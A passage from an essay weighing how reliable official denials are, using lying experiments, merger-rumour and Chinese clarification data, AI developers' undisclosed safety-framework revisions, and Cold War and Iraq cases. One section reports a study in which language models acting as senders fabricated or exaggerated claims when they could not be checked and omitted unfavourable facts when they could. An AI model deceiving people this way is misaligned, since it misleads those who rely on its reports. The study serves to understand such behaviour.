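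In another experiment, a computer made the draw and recorded it, so the researchers could later tell who had lied. People overstated their results significantly less, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no material consequences. Leading people to expect more lying from others had no significant effect. The explanations that fit all the test results combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

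By analogy, a guilty company should find it easier to deny an unlikely allegation, as the denial game also implies. Denials should also be more reliable about matters recorded in company files that other people can consult than about private conversations. Both points are extrapolations from experiments in which people reported draws.

People who lie often stop short of the biggest lie. In almost all the treatments with six possible results, participants reported the second-best one more than a sixth of the time. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five gives up some money to look less like a liar. This fits Kartik's model of lying costs, in which the truth tends to be somewhat worse than a modest admission suggests.

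### Lying at someone else's expense

A false denial usually misleads someone who will act on it, and in 2005 the economist Uri Gneezy published an experiment on this kind of lie. A sender knew what two options would pay each player. A receiver, who knew nothing about the payments, had to choose an option after the sender said which would earn the receiver more. Gneezy varied the payments and ran a comparison in which the sender chose the option, and so could get the better payment without lying. The figures come from Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, except for the last column, which is the third column divided by the fourth.

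| If the receiver takes the truly better option | If the receiver takes the other option | Senders who lied | Senders who chose the other option when no lie was needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender $5, receiver $6 | Sender $6, receiver $5 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Sender $5, receiver $15 | Sender $6, receiver $5 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| Sender $5, receiver $15 | Sender $15, receiver $5 | 52% | 91% | 57% |

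People lied more when they gained more, and less when they did more harm. This suggests that people weigh each lie by its consequences, but Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, found that the data also fit a simpler explanation, in which some people never lie and the others lie whenever they prefer the result. On this reading, larger gains increase lying only because more people want the outcome, and a fairly steady share of those people, about half, will lie to get it. Their new experiments didn't rule this out. The urn experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since there the amount of lying changed with the odds alone.

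If half of guilty companies lied, 150 of them would deny, as would the 700 innocent ones, and a denial would leave the probability of guilt at 18%. That is twice the figure from the coin flips but still well below 30%.

Battigalli and colleagues explain Gneezy's results by guilt, which they model as a dislike of leaving someone with less than you believe that person expected. The model can also explain why people lie freely in some settings. Their main example is the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who lied to an opponent after a hand about the cards he had held. Hellmuth writes that he never lies outside poker but regards this as part of bluffing. The opponent probably expected a lie, so there was no trust to betray. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning partly explains used-car sales and politicians' promises. It may also apply to official denials. If a spokesperson thinks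 that reporters discount every denial, guilt is little reason to tell the truth.

### How far listeners trust what they hear

In Gneezy's experiment, about 80% of receivers did what the message recommended. They didn't know that their interests conflicted with the sender's, so they weren't necessarily gullible. But in the version with the most to gain from lying, senders recommended the option that was worse for the receiver slightly more than half the time.

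*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which both players could see that their interests conflicted. The participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in sessions of 28 to 32 people. A sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and told a receiver what it supposedly was. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret, while the sender earned most if the receiver's pick was higher than the secret by a fixed gap. Both players knew these payments. Cai and Wang compared their results with the most informative outcome that theory allows, using correlations, where 1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none.

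| Gap between the two players' ideal choices | Truth and message, predicted | Truth and message, actual | Message and choice, predicted | Message and choice, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but they always carried some information. With a gap of 4, when a sender announced 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 5 in 29%, and above 5 in only 11%. Senders exaggerated, but a receiver who heard "5" could still infer that the number was probably low.

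Receivers made poor use of the information in the messages. With a gap of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 would have earned about 72 points a round on average. The actual average was 66, because receivers tended to trust the messages too much. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned over a session of 31 rounds. A reader who knows that a company's denials are somewhat informative can likewise give each one too much weight.

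Cai and Wang's senders could send only numbers, whereas official denials are written in prose. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suspected that restricting senders to numbers encouraged exaggeration and made talk look more informative than it really is. They recruited 74 people in Pittsburgh for a similar game and let some senders type whatever they liked. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. But when interests conflicted most, free text raised senders' average payoff by $1.16 a round and receivers' by only 14 cents, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

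Communication was worse with two competing senders. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives addressed one receiver at the same time. Exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. A disputed news story often has a similar structure, with a company on one side and a rival, a litigant or a former employee on the other, so games with a single speaker may overstate how much readers can learn from such disputes.

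### What listeners make of silence

Unravelling happens only if listeners treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could truthfully reveal private information or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

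Readers of news about companies and armies seldom get that feedback, because so many denials are never shown to be true or false. In the earlier example, a missing denial should raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 68%, but a reader like these receivers would end up well below 68%. This makes "no comment" attractive to a guilty company, which avoids the risk of a false statement and draws less suspicion than it should.

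In the first version of their study, Jin and colleagues partly corrected receivers' mistakes by showing them how often senders at each quality level disclosed. The equivalent for denials would be a record of how often each company answers allegations that later prove true and how often it answers false ones. Such a record would be hard to compile, but it would help more than advice to be sceptical.

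### When the speakers and listeners are AI models

The experiment in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) varied how easily listeners could check claims, but its subjects were five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, rather than people. In a game called MixTalk, one model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another tried to work out the truth. Each case had 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. The receiving model could pay for a limited number of checks, and the sending model was penalized if a check exposed a false claim.

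The researchers then paired one sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, with one receiver, GPT-5-mini, and changed the rules. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, invention largely stopped, but the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's judgments were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. Because the rule change that removed the checks also made claims free, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the extra lying.

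GPT-5-mini was one of the best receivers overall, but its distrust also led it to reject true claims that made up about 22% of the information by importance. Errors of that kind harm innocent speakers. Sending and receiving also seemed to be different skills, since the strongest senders tended to be weak receivers and vice versa.

These models followed instructions about what to maximise, so their behaviour is evidence about incentives, not about human conscience. They switched from making false claims to leaving things out when false claims became easy to catch. Companies that answer a detailed report with a narrow denial may be responding to the same incentive.

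### From one person to a press office

All the human experiments so far asked individuals to speak for themselves. In a company, lawyers and press staff draft the denial, executives approve it, and the engineers who know what happened may never see it. Companies certainly do deceive, and Gibson, Tanner and Wagner write in *Preferences for Truthfulness* that examples of disastrous dishonesty "abound in the corporate world". But such examples don't show how often companies lie, because nobody counts the times a company could have lied and didn't.

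The pooled die-roll studies don't settle how often people lie on behalf of an organization either. Abeler and colleagues included only tasks in which one participant's pay didn't depend on what other participants did, whereas coworkers' bonuses and jobs often do depend on one another. The pool includes bankers, but they were reporting private draws, not speaking for a bank.

Each motive for honesty probably works differently in an organisation. A spokesperson who relies on a briefing can repeat a falsehood without lying, and so may never feel uncomfortable. A professional may also see a misleading statement as part of the job, as Hellmuth saw his lie about his cards. The wish to look honest may carry over better, since a company has a reputation to protect and its staff can often see the records. Lawyers also discourage lying, but they usually focus on whether a sentence is literally false.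 The likely result is fewer outright lies and more statements that are true but misleading.

The approval process matters too. Suppose that half of all people would lie for their employer and half never would, roughly the split in Gneezy's data, and that everyone involved knows the truth. Suppose also that 300 of the same 1,000 allegations are true and that every innocent company denies.

| Whose willingness to lie is needed | Guilty companies that deny | Probability of guilt after a denial |
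|---|---|---|
| One person, picked at random | 50% | 18% |
| Any one of three people | 88% | 27% |
| All three people | 13% | 5% |

The honesty of individual employees matters a lot if an engineer, a lawyer and an executive must each approve a statement, because any of them can block a lie. It hardly matters if an executive can keep asking until someone agrees to put the statement out. The figures assume that the three decide independently. But colleagues influence each other, and a firm may hire or promote people who go along, which would bring the last row closer to the first. A company can also keep the people who sign from learning what happened, and then their signatures add no evidence.

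## Counts of how official statements turned out

Unlike laboratory games, records can show how often press offices lie, in fields where many companies or governments answered similar allegations and the truth later came out. Takeover rumours fit this description best, because it later becomes clear whether a bid was made. The records on stock-market rumours in China and on currency devaluations are less complete. For AI developers, the closest counts cover promises rather than denials.

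### Takeover rumours

*Clearly Heard on the Street* (Pound and Zeckhauser, 1990) counted how many takeover rumours were followed by a bid. It took 42 rumours from the *Wall Street Journal*'s daily "Heard on the Street" column for 1983 to 1985, keeping those that analysts broadly agreed on and that filled nearly the whole column. Within a year, 18 of the 42 companies had received a bid, but only two of those bids came in the first 50 days. Earlier researchers had started with companies that received bids and looked back for rumours, so they missed every rumour that came to nothing.

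*Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) uses a larger sample, 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011, and traces each to the first article that reported it. A third of the rumours came true, meaning that someone made a public bid within a year. Bloomberg's data, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Remember that Merger Rumor?*, give a lower figure, partly because they count only companies that were acquired.

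| Sample | Period | What counts as coming true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 rumours in one newspaper column | 1983–85 | A bid within a year | 43% |
| 501 first reports of a rumour | 2000–11 | A bid within a year | 33% |
| The same 501 | 2000–11 | A bid within a month from a bidder the article named | 8% |
| 717 companies, subject of 1,875 rumours | 2005–10 | The company was acquired | 14.5% |

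These are hit rates for rumours, and they don't show how often a company that denied one was telling the truth. They are useful as priors, but they need to be compared with how often other companies are acquired. According to TribLive's *Short selling on corporate takeover rumors can pay off*, which also draws on Bloomberg's data, companies in merger stories were no more likely to be acquired within a year than other companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, so on those figures the average rumour was not evidence that a company would be acquired in that time.

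Ahern and Sosyura recorded how the target companies responded. In 46% of cases the company declined to comment, and in another 38% the article didn't mention any request for comment. Companies confirmed 3.2% of the rumours and denied 3.8%, or about 19 denials in twelve years.

Their regression compares denied rumours with those on which the company declined to comment, controlling for company size, industry, year and the details of the article. It implies that a denial multiplied the odds of a bid by about 0.37 and a confirmation by about 3.4. If a rumour had a one-in-three chance of coming true after a "no comment", it would have about a 16% chance after a denial and about a 63% chance after a confirmation.

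The figure for confirmations is statistically solid, but the one for denials isn't. There are so few denials that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 2.2, so the data are compatible with a denial being excellent evidence that a claim is false, no evidence either way, or even evidence that the claim is true.

Even with a larger sample, the one-year test could misclassify denials. A false denial of merger talks would look honest if the talks then collapsed, and a truthful denial in January would look dishonest if an uninvited bidder appeared in October.

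The article's content was a better guide than the denial to whether a merger rumour would come true. Rumours that described talks as under way had 3.7 times the odds of coming true of those that were pure speculation, and naming a price nearly doubled the odds. Rumours reported with vague words such as "maybe" and "conceivable" tended to fail. Whether the source was anonymous made no detectable difference. The odds were 1.65 times as high for companies without a highly valued brand as for companies with one, possibly because newspapers apply a lower standard to stories that many people will read. The same may not hold for leaks about famous AI developers, because a leaked safety report is very different from a merger rumour, but if it does, readers should start with somewhat more doubt about those stories.

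### Why companies rarely deny rumours

*How Does a Firm's Rumor Response Practice Affect Investors' Reactions to Rumors?* (Seto, 2022) cites a survey in which public relations chiefs at large American companies heard a worrying rumour almost once a week on average. Companies publicly answer few of these rumours. The National Investor Relations Institute, a US professional body, recommends not commenting on rumours because any comment might mislead someone and create a legal liability. Basic took that risk with its merger denials.

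In the denial game, denials are informative at modest penalties when silence is also acceptable. American merger rumours seem to meet that condition. The estimate, 0.37, is in the expected direction, but 19 denials are too few to confirm it.

Companies are also selective about responding to more serious accusations. Activist short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish reports with allegations against it. In *Responding to activist short sellers*, Brendel and Ryans (2021) found that the accused companies answered only 31% of these reports, and answered more often when the report contained new evidence or the share price fell sharply. They also found that companies that didn't respond suffered fewer adverse outcomes.

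Denials in a collection of company answers may well precede bad news more often than silence does, but that wouldn't make silence a sign of innocence. Companies can ignore weak allegations, so the ones they answer tend to be stronger. The collection would therefore include a disproportionate number of companies in real trouble, and the pattern could appear even if denying had no effect on the outcome.

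### When companies must answer

Since January 2007, Chinese regulations have required listed companies to respond publicly to widely circulated rumours that could move their share price. Penalties for not responding range from public reprimands to fines and bans from the market. Because they cannot legally stay silent about such rumours, Chinese companies issue far more denials than companies under the American system.

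Li, Walsh and colleagues collected 3,515 of these announcements from the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges for 2007 to 2022 in *Rumor and Clarification*. They matched 2,229 of them to the original rumour and classed about 86% of the rumours as false. Fewer than 7% were about mergers. The largest groups concerned companies' operations and performance (42%) and violations of laws or rules (27%), which makes the sample closer to allegations against AI developers.

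The 86% is the share of rumours that companies denied. It does not measure how often denials were accurate, because Li and colleagues judged whether each rumour was true from the company's own announcement. Companies admitted the other 14%, and how many of the denials were honest depends on what share of the true rumours companies admitted. The table assumes that no company admits to a false rumour.

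| Guilty companies that admit the rumour | Rumours that are true | Denials that are false |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 0% |
| Half | 28% | 16% |
| One in five | 70% | 65% |

All three rows fit the data equally well. To choose between them, someone would have to follow each denial for a year or two and see whether a regulator, a court or the company's later accounts contradicted it.

Li and colleagues prepared their sample to study share prices, and some of the steps they took would make it harder to count how companies' statements turned out. They dropped cases in which they could no longer find the rumour online, sometimes because websites had removed it. They say that Baidu, China's dominant search engine, sometimes filters out stories that a company has declared false, and they used Google to fill the gaps. They also removed announcements by the same company within 120 days of each other,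 so a company that denied a story in March and admitted it in May might appear only once.

Other researchers have used Chinese clarifications to study investors. *Can Rumor Clarification Eliminate the Effects of Rumors?* (Ji, Yan and Yu, 2020) measured how share prices moved around 832 of them. Yang and Luo (2014) found that investors couldn't tell rumours that proved true from those that proved false, or strong denials from weak ones. Share prices after a denial are therefore poor evidence of whether it was true.

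### Denials of a coming devaluation

Governments that fix or manage their exchange rate have strong reasons to deny that they are about to devalue. If a finance minister admitted to such a plan, people would rush to sell the currency, and a "no comment" might do nearly as much damage.

Frankel (2005), in *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries*, found that political leaders in those countries were almost twice as likely to lose office in the six months after a currency crash as at other times, whether or not the devaluation was part of an International Monetary Fund programme. World Commerce Review's *Elections and devaluations* attributes the unpopularity of devaluations partly to more expensive imports and partly to the harm to borrowers whose debts grow when the currency falls. It adds that governments have an incentive to spend their reserves more freely on defending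 the currency as the end of their term approaches.

Frankel measured how much devaluing raises a leader's risk of losing office, not how often denials turned out to be false. The figure may also overstate the effect, since a bad economy can cause both a currency crash and a change of leader. It still helps in estimating the likelihood ratio of a denial. Ministers almost always deny that they will devalue, whether or not they plan to, so the ratio is close to 1. It would stay there even if lying carried a fairly heavy penalty, because admitting the plan would do a minister more harm.

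The number of these denials that count as false depends on how long a period each one is taken to cover. Suppose a minister says "we will not devalue" once a month for five years, and the government devalues just after the sixtieth statement. If each denial covers only the following month, 59 were true and one was false. If each covers the indefinite future, all 60 were false. A researcher has to fix the period before looking at the outcome, to avoid choosing whichever reading makes the better story.

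### The selection problem

A list of exposed lies can't show how often officials lie. Someone who starts from currency crashes and looks up what the minister said beforehand will find a false denial nearly every time, but will miss the many denials from years when the currency held.

Collections of settled denials are skewed toward false ones, because true denials are usually harder to prove than false ones are to expose, and few people go back after coverage ends to record that a denial was true.

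The earlier example, in which 270 of 956 denials (28%) were false, can show how much this matters. We assume that a fifth of the false denials (54) are eventually exposed, and vary how often true denials are proven true.

| Chance that someone proves a true denial | Denials contradicted | Denials borne out | False share of settled denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54 | 14 | 80% |
| 10% | 54 | 69 | 44% |
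| 20% | 54 | 137 | 28% |

The speakers are equally honest in every row, but the settled cases reflect their honesty accurately only in the last row, where true and false denials are equally likely to be settled. The takeover studies come near this condition because they treat every rumour as settled after a year, whatever the company said. Allegations about secret systems have no such deadline, and the party that issued the denial often controls the evidence.

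Well-kept secrets make official denials look more reliable than they are, because a count of false denials misses those that were never exposed. The bias is stronger if the agency keeping the secrets publishes proof whenever it is innocent. Without some idea of how denials get confirmed or disproved, a reader can't tell whether a list overstates or understates their reliability.

### Promises by AI developers

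In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. The scores were based only on material that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports.

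The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Some companies had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, and several of those that scored zero on securing model weights did little model development. A positive score is also limited evidence, because it rests on what the company says about itself.

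For denials, the scores mainly show how little outsiders can check. If one of those 11 companies denied an allegation that it guarded its weights carelessly, readers would have almost no information from the company to check the denial against. The chance of exposure, *p* in the denial game, would be low unless an insider spoke up or someone stole the weights.

### Changes that developers did not announce

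Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and sometimes revise them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, checked whether developers disclosed what they had changed. The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and looked for each change in the changelog or announcement that came with the new version. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. xAI published no account of its changes for its four pairs, so the rates below come from the other eight.

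Developers failed to disclose 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%, on a strict standard that required their account to identify the specific commitment and the direction in which it had changed. On a lenient standard, which required the account only to name the commitment or its general type, 30% were undisclosed. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict standard, developers left 70% of these changes undisclosed, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

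In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind had defined a threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The revision dropped that figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". In another, OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 changelog items mentioned the change.

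The exact rates depend on judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu ruled on the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, the strict rate changed by only a few points, but they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. Counting by section of a document instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%.

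A silent change is an omission, so the 64% does not directly measure how often AI developers' denials are false. Nobody had accused these companies of anything when they wrote their changelogs, and Zhu makes no claim about their motives. A company that left a weakened commitment out of its announcement might have confirmed it immediately if a reporter had asked.

Silence isn't strong evidence about the direction of a change either. In the eight pairs, 78% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings. The share was only slightly higher, 82%, among changes the developer didn't announce, and it was 69% among those it did.

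The pattern suggests that misleading statements about a framework will tend to omit changes to its commitments rather than deny them, because anyone can disprove a denial by comparing the two published versions. Omission was also safer in the MixTalk game once the listener could check every claim. When a developer says it has told the public about its revisions, the text of the old version is better evidence of what changed than the changelog.

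Zhu's review of related work covers scorecards of safety frameworks, indexes of corporate transparency, and the AI Policy Watchtower, where the nonprofit Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies. None of these counts denials. Such a count may still exist, since Zhu wasn't looking for one.

Anyone making a reliable count would have to start from allegations as they appear and record every response, including silence. They would also have to decide in advance what each denial covers and when to judge it. Many cases would stay unresolved for years.

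## Government denials before AI that were later settled

Captured pilots, leaked files, opened archives and changes of regime have settled some old disputes about government secrets, so what officials said at the time can now be checked. Of the six denials below, four were false and two were true. That ratio can't be used to estimate how often governments lie, because anyone choosing such cases already knows how they ended.

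### The U-2 cover story

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, near Sverdlovsk in the Urals. Four days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down an American plane, but he didn't mention that they had the pilot. The State Department replied that it might be a NASA weather research plane that had gone missing after leaving Turkey. It said the pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen and might have fainted while the autopilot carried him over the border. On 6 May a spokesman added that there had been no deliberate violation of Soviet airspace "and there never has been".

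The next day Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and had confessed, and displayed photographs of Soviet airfields from the plane. According to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960), he said he had held this back "to see what the Americans would invent". The State Department then conceded that a spy flight had probably taken place but claimed Washington hadn't authorised it. This second denial lasted two days, until Secretary of State Christian Herter said the president had directed the flights.

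The government had strong reasons to keep the flight secret. Khrushchev and President Eisenhower were due to meet in Paris on 16 May, and the plane had really taken off from Pakistan, whose president wanted the Americans to stick to the cover story. Officials also thought exposure was unlikely. Douglas Dillon, who was acting secretary of state when the plane went down, recalls in ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015), a collection of diplomats' recollections, that they expected the plane to have been destroyed and thought the pilot was probably dead. Officials had prepared the weather story long before. When NASA released it, Dillon knew it was false because radar had tracked the flight deep into the Soviet Union.

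These officials' estimate of *p*, the chance of exposure in the denial game, was far too low because the only party that could check their story already had the proof. Khrushchev's first announcement had been vague, and someone who makes a vague accusation may be holding evidence back.

Dillon thought the admission did more damage than the lie. He believed the Soviets would have gone ahead with the summit if Eisenhower had said he was sorry and hadn't known about the flight. Instead, Eisenhower took full responsibility on 11 May, and Khrushchev broke off the summit when the Americans refused his demand to condemn the flight and punish those responsible. Nobody can know whether a third denial would have saved the summit.

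### James Clapper's answer to the Senate

On 12 March 2013, at an open hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No sir", then added "Not wittingly". According to Wyden, Clapper's office had received the question a day in advance (Texas Public Radio, 2013).

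In June, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Clapper then gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In a television interview quoted in Mediaite's *James Clapper Apologizes For NSA Testimony, Upgrades ‘Least Truthful’ Answer To ‘Erroneous’*, he said he had replied in the "most truthful, or least untruthful, manner", which suggests that he was knowingly protecting a secret. But in a letter to the committee's chair dated 21 June, a passage of which Lawfare published, Clapper (2013) wrote that he "simply didn't think of" Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for the phone programme. The leaked documents contradict his denial whichever explanation is true, but the denial was a lie only if the first is.

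The people who could check this denial did so quickly, but the programme was classified, so the false answer stayed on the public record until the leak almost three months later. According to Clapper's letter, as quoted in The Hill's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for ‘erroneous’ statement to Congress*, his staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing. Clapper could have declined to answer in public, although after such a direct question many people would have taken a refusal as a yes.

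### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their own territory, facing outward. An inland radar could also help direct defensive missiles, which the treaty restricted. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a radar thirty storeys tall near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. It insisted the station was for tracking satellites.

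Nobody can hide a building that size for long, though clouds and the long Arctic night delayed its discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* noted that Americans could also tell it was the wrong kind of radar for tracking satellites. A letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Violation* recalls that four former officials, among them Robert McNamara and George Kennan, called the radar a violation in 1984, before the Reagan administration published the same accusation.

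Soviet officials privately agreed that the radar broke the treaty. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes a December 1986 memo in which Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, acknowledged this. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to show the site to members of Congress, who came away with more than 1,000 photographs. Two months later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and other senior officials signed a paper proposing to seek American concessions in return for action on the radar. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the paper two years earlier.

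The American accusation was also partly wrong. The Pentagon called the site a battle-management station, meant to direct defensive missiles. But a CIA report of June 1986, made public only in 2000, concluded that the Soviets had built the radar to close a gap in their early-warning network, and had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. So the Soviet government was right to deny the most alarming version of the charge, even though it had broken the treaty and was lying about the radar's purpose.

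### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. After reports of an accident at a military laboratory reached the Western press, the Soviet news agency TASS said in a March 1980 article, "A Germ of Lying", that the outbreak was natural. Soviet officials maintained that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. An accident at the laboratory would have suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which it had signed.

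The Soviet state controlled almost all the evidence that could have settled the question. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented a detailed account of 96 cases, including autopsy data, in the United States. Wampler and Blanton (2001) report in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, found this account "completely plausible" and told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

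Meselson had reasons for this view. Anthrax was endemic in the region, livestock had died of it, and the same American agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, later found unsubstantiated. But he judged the Soviet account largely on evidence that Soviet officials had chosen to show him, so he had not verified it.

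In February 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological weapons facility. That May, he said in a published interview that the KGB had admitted the military was the cause. Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992 and again in 1993.

The hospital records were gone, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked from a list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) maps where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty were in a strip about 4 km long running south from the military laboratory, Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew along that line for most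 of 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Five patients from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not produce this pattern of deaths and illness.

This evidence contradicted the meat story but left open whether the spores came from defensive research, which the convention allowed. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount consistent with such research. American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds. People in the Soviet programme later revealed that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant that produced anthrax, which supported the Americans' view. In 1998, a Russian general was still denying that the military had caused the deaths.

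### Germ warfare in Korea

North Korea first accused the United States of using biological weapons in May 1951, during the Korean War, and China and the Soviet Union joined a much larger campaign of accusations early in 1952. Leitenberg (2019) recounts that American officials repeatedly and categorically denied the charge. They would have had strong reason to deny it even if it had been true, because the accusations were damaging the country's reputation in much of the world.

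The alleged attacks were on territory the accusers controlled, so the United States couldn't open the sites to inspectors. In 1952 it asked for an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the UN Security Council. The request was only weak evidence for the American denial, because a guilty government that expected a veto could have made it just as safely.

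The best evidence came from the accusers' side, in Soviet documents that researchers obtained in January 1998. According to Leitenberg, they show in detail that the accusations were fraudulent. The Cold War International History Project, which published them in English, warned that they were handwritten copies made in a Moscow archive, which nobody had checked against the originals. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era `Documents'* objects that the documents came from an unidentified source through a journalist at a right-wing Japanese newspaper.

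That objection was reasonable in 1998, but other evidence has since appeared. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg 2016) cites two further documents that authenticate the first set. The Wilson Center, which published that paper, also describes a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health division in Korea. Wu calls the episode a "false alarm" and writes that the Americans used no biological weapons. A Chinese officer had no obvious reason to clear the United States, so the memoir makes it much easier to conclude that the American denial was borne out after about 46 years.

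### Iraq's declaration of 2002

In December 2002, under a UN Security Council resolution, Iraq submitted a long declaration stating that it no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The American and British governments dismissed it and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". The group's head, Charles Duelfer, allowed a small possibility that some weapons remained. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) called Iraq's declaration the most accurate account of its weapons programmes yet assembled.

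Iraq had given people good reasons to doubt its denials. For four years after the 1991 Gulf War it denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme, and then admitted to one. It had also destroyed many of its chemical weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and kept poor records of the destruction, so some of the evidence that would have cleared it was gone. A shell missing from an inventory could have been either destroyed or hidden.

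Saddam Hussein also wanted some people to doubt the denial. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer's team found a strategy of deliberate ambiguity, aimed mainly at deterring Iran. According to PBS (2004), Saddam believed that weapons of mass destruction had helped Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Yet he needed the Security Council to believe that Iraq no longer had them. Even Iraqi insiders were poor witnesses, because many senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed.

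Iraq's declaration that it had no banned weapons would have been weak evidence even from a government with a better record, because a government hiding such weapons would almost certainly have said the same. Suppose a reader thought it 80% likely that Iraq had them. If a guilty Iraq would have denied it 95% of the time and an innocent one always, the denial lowers that estimate only to 79%. Inspections could provide much stronger evidence. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left in March 2003. If they had a 60% chance of finding any weapons that existed, this lowers the estimate to about 60%, and if they had a 90% chance, to about 28%. The declaration mattered mostly because it gave the inspectors specific claims to check.

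The declaration was accurate only about the time it was made. The Survey Group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan for doing so.

### The six cases side by side

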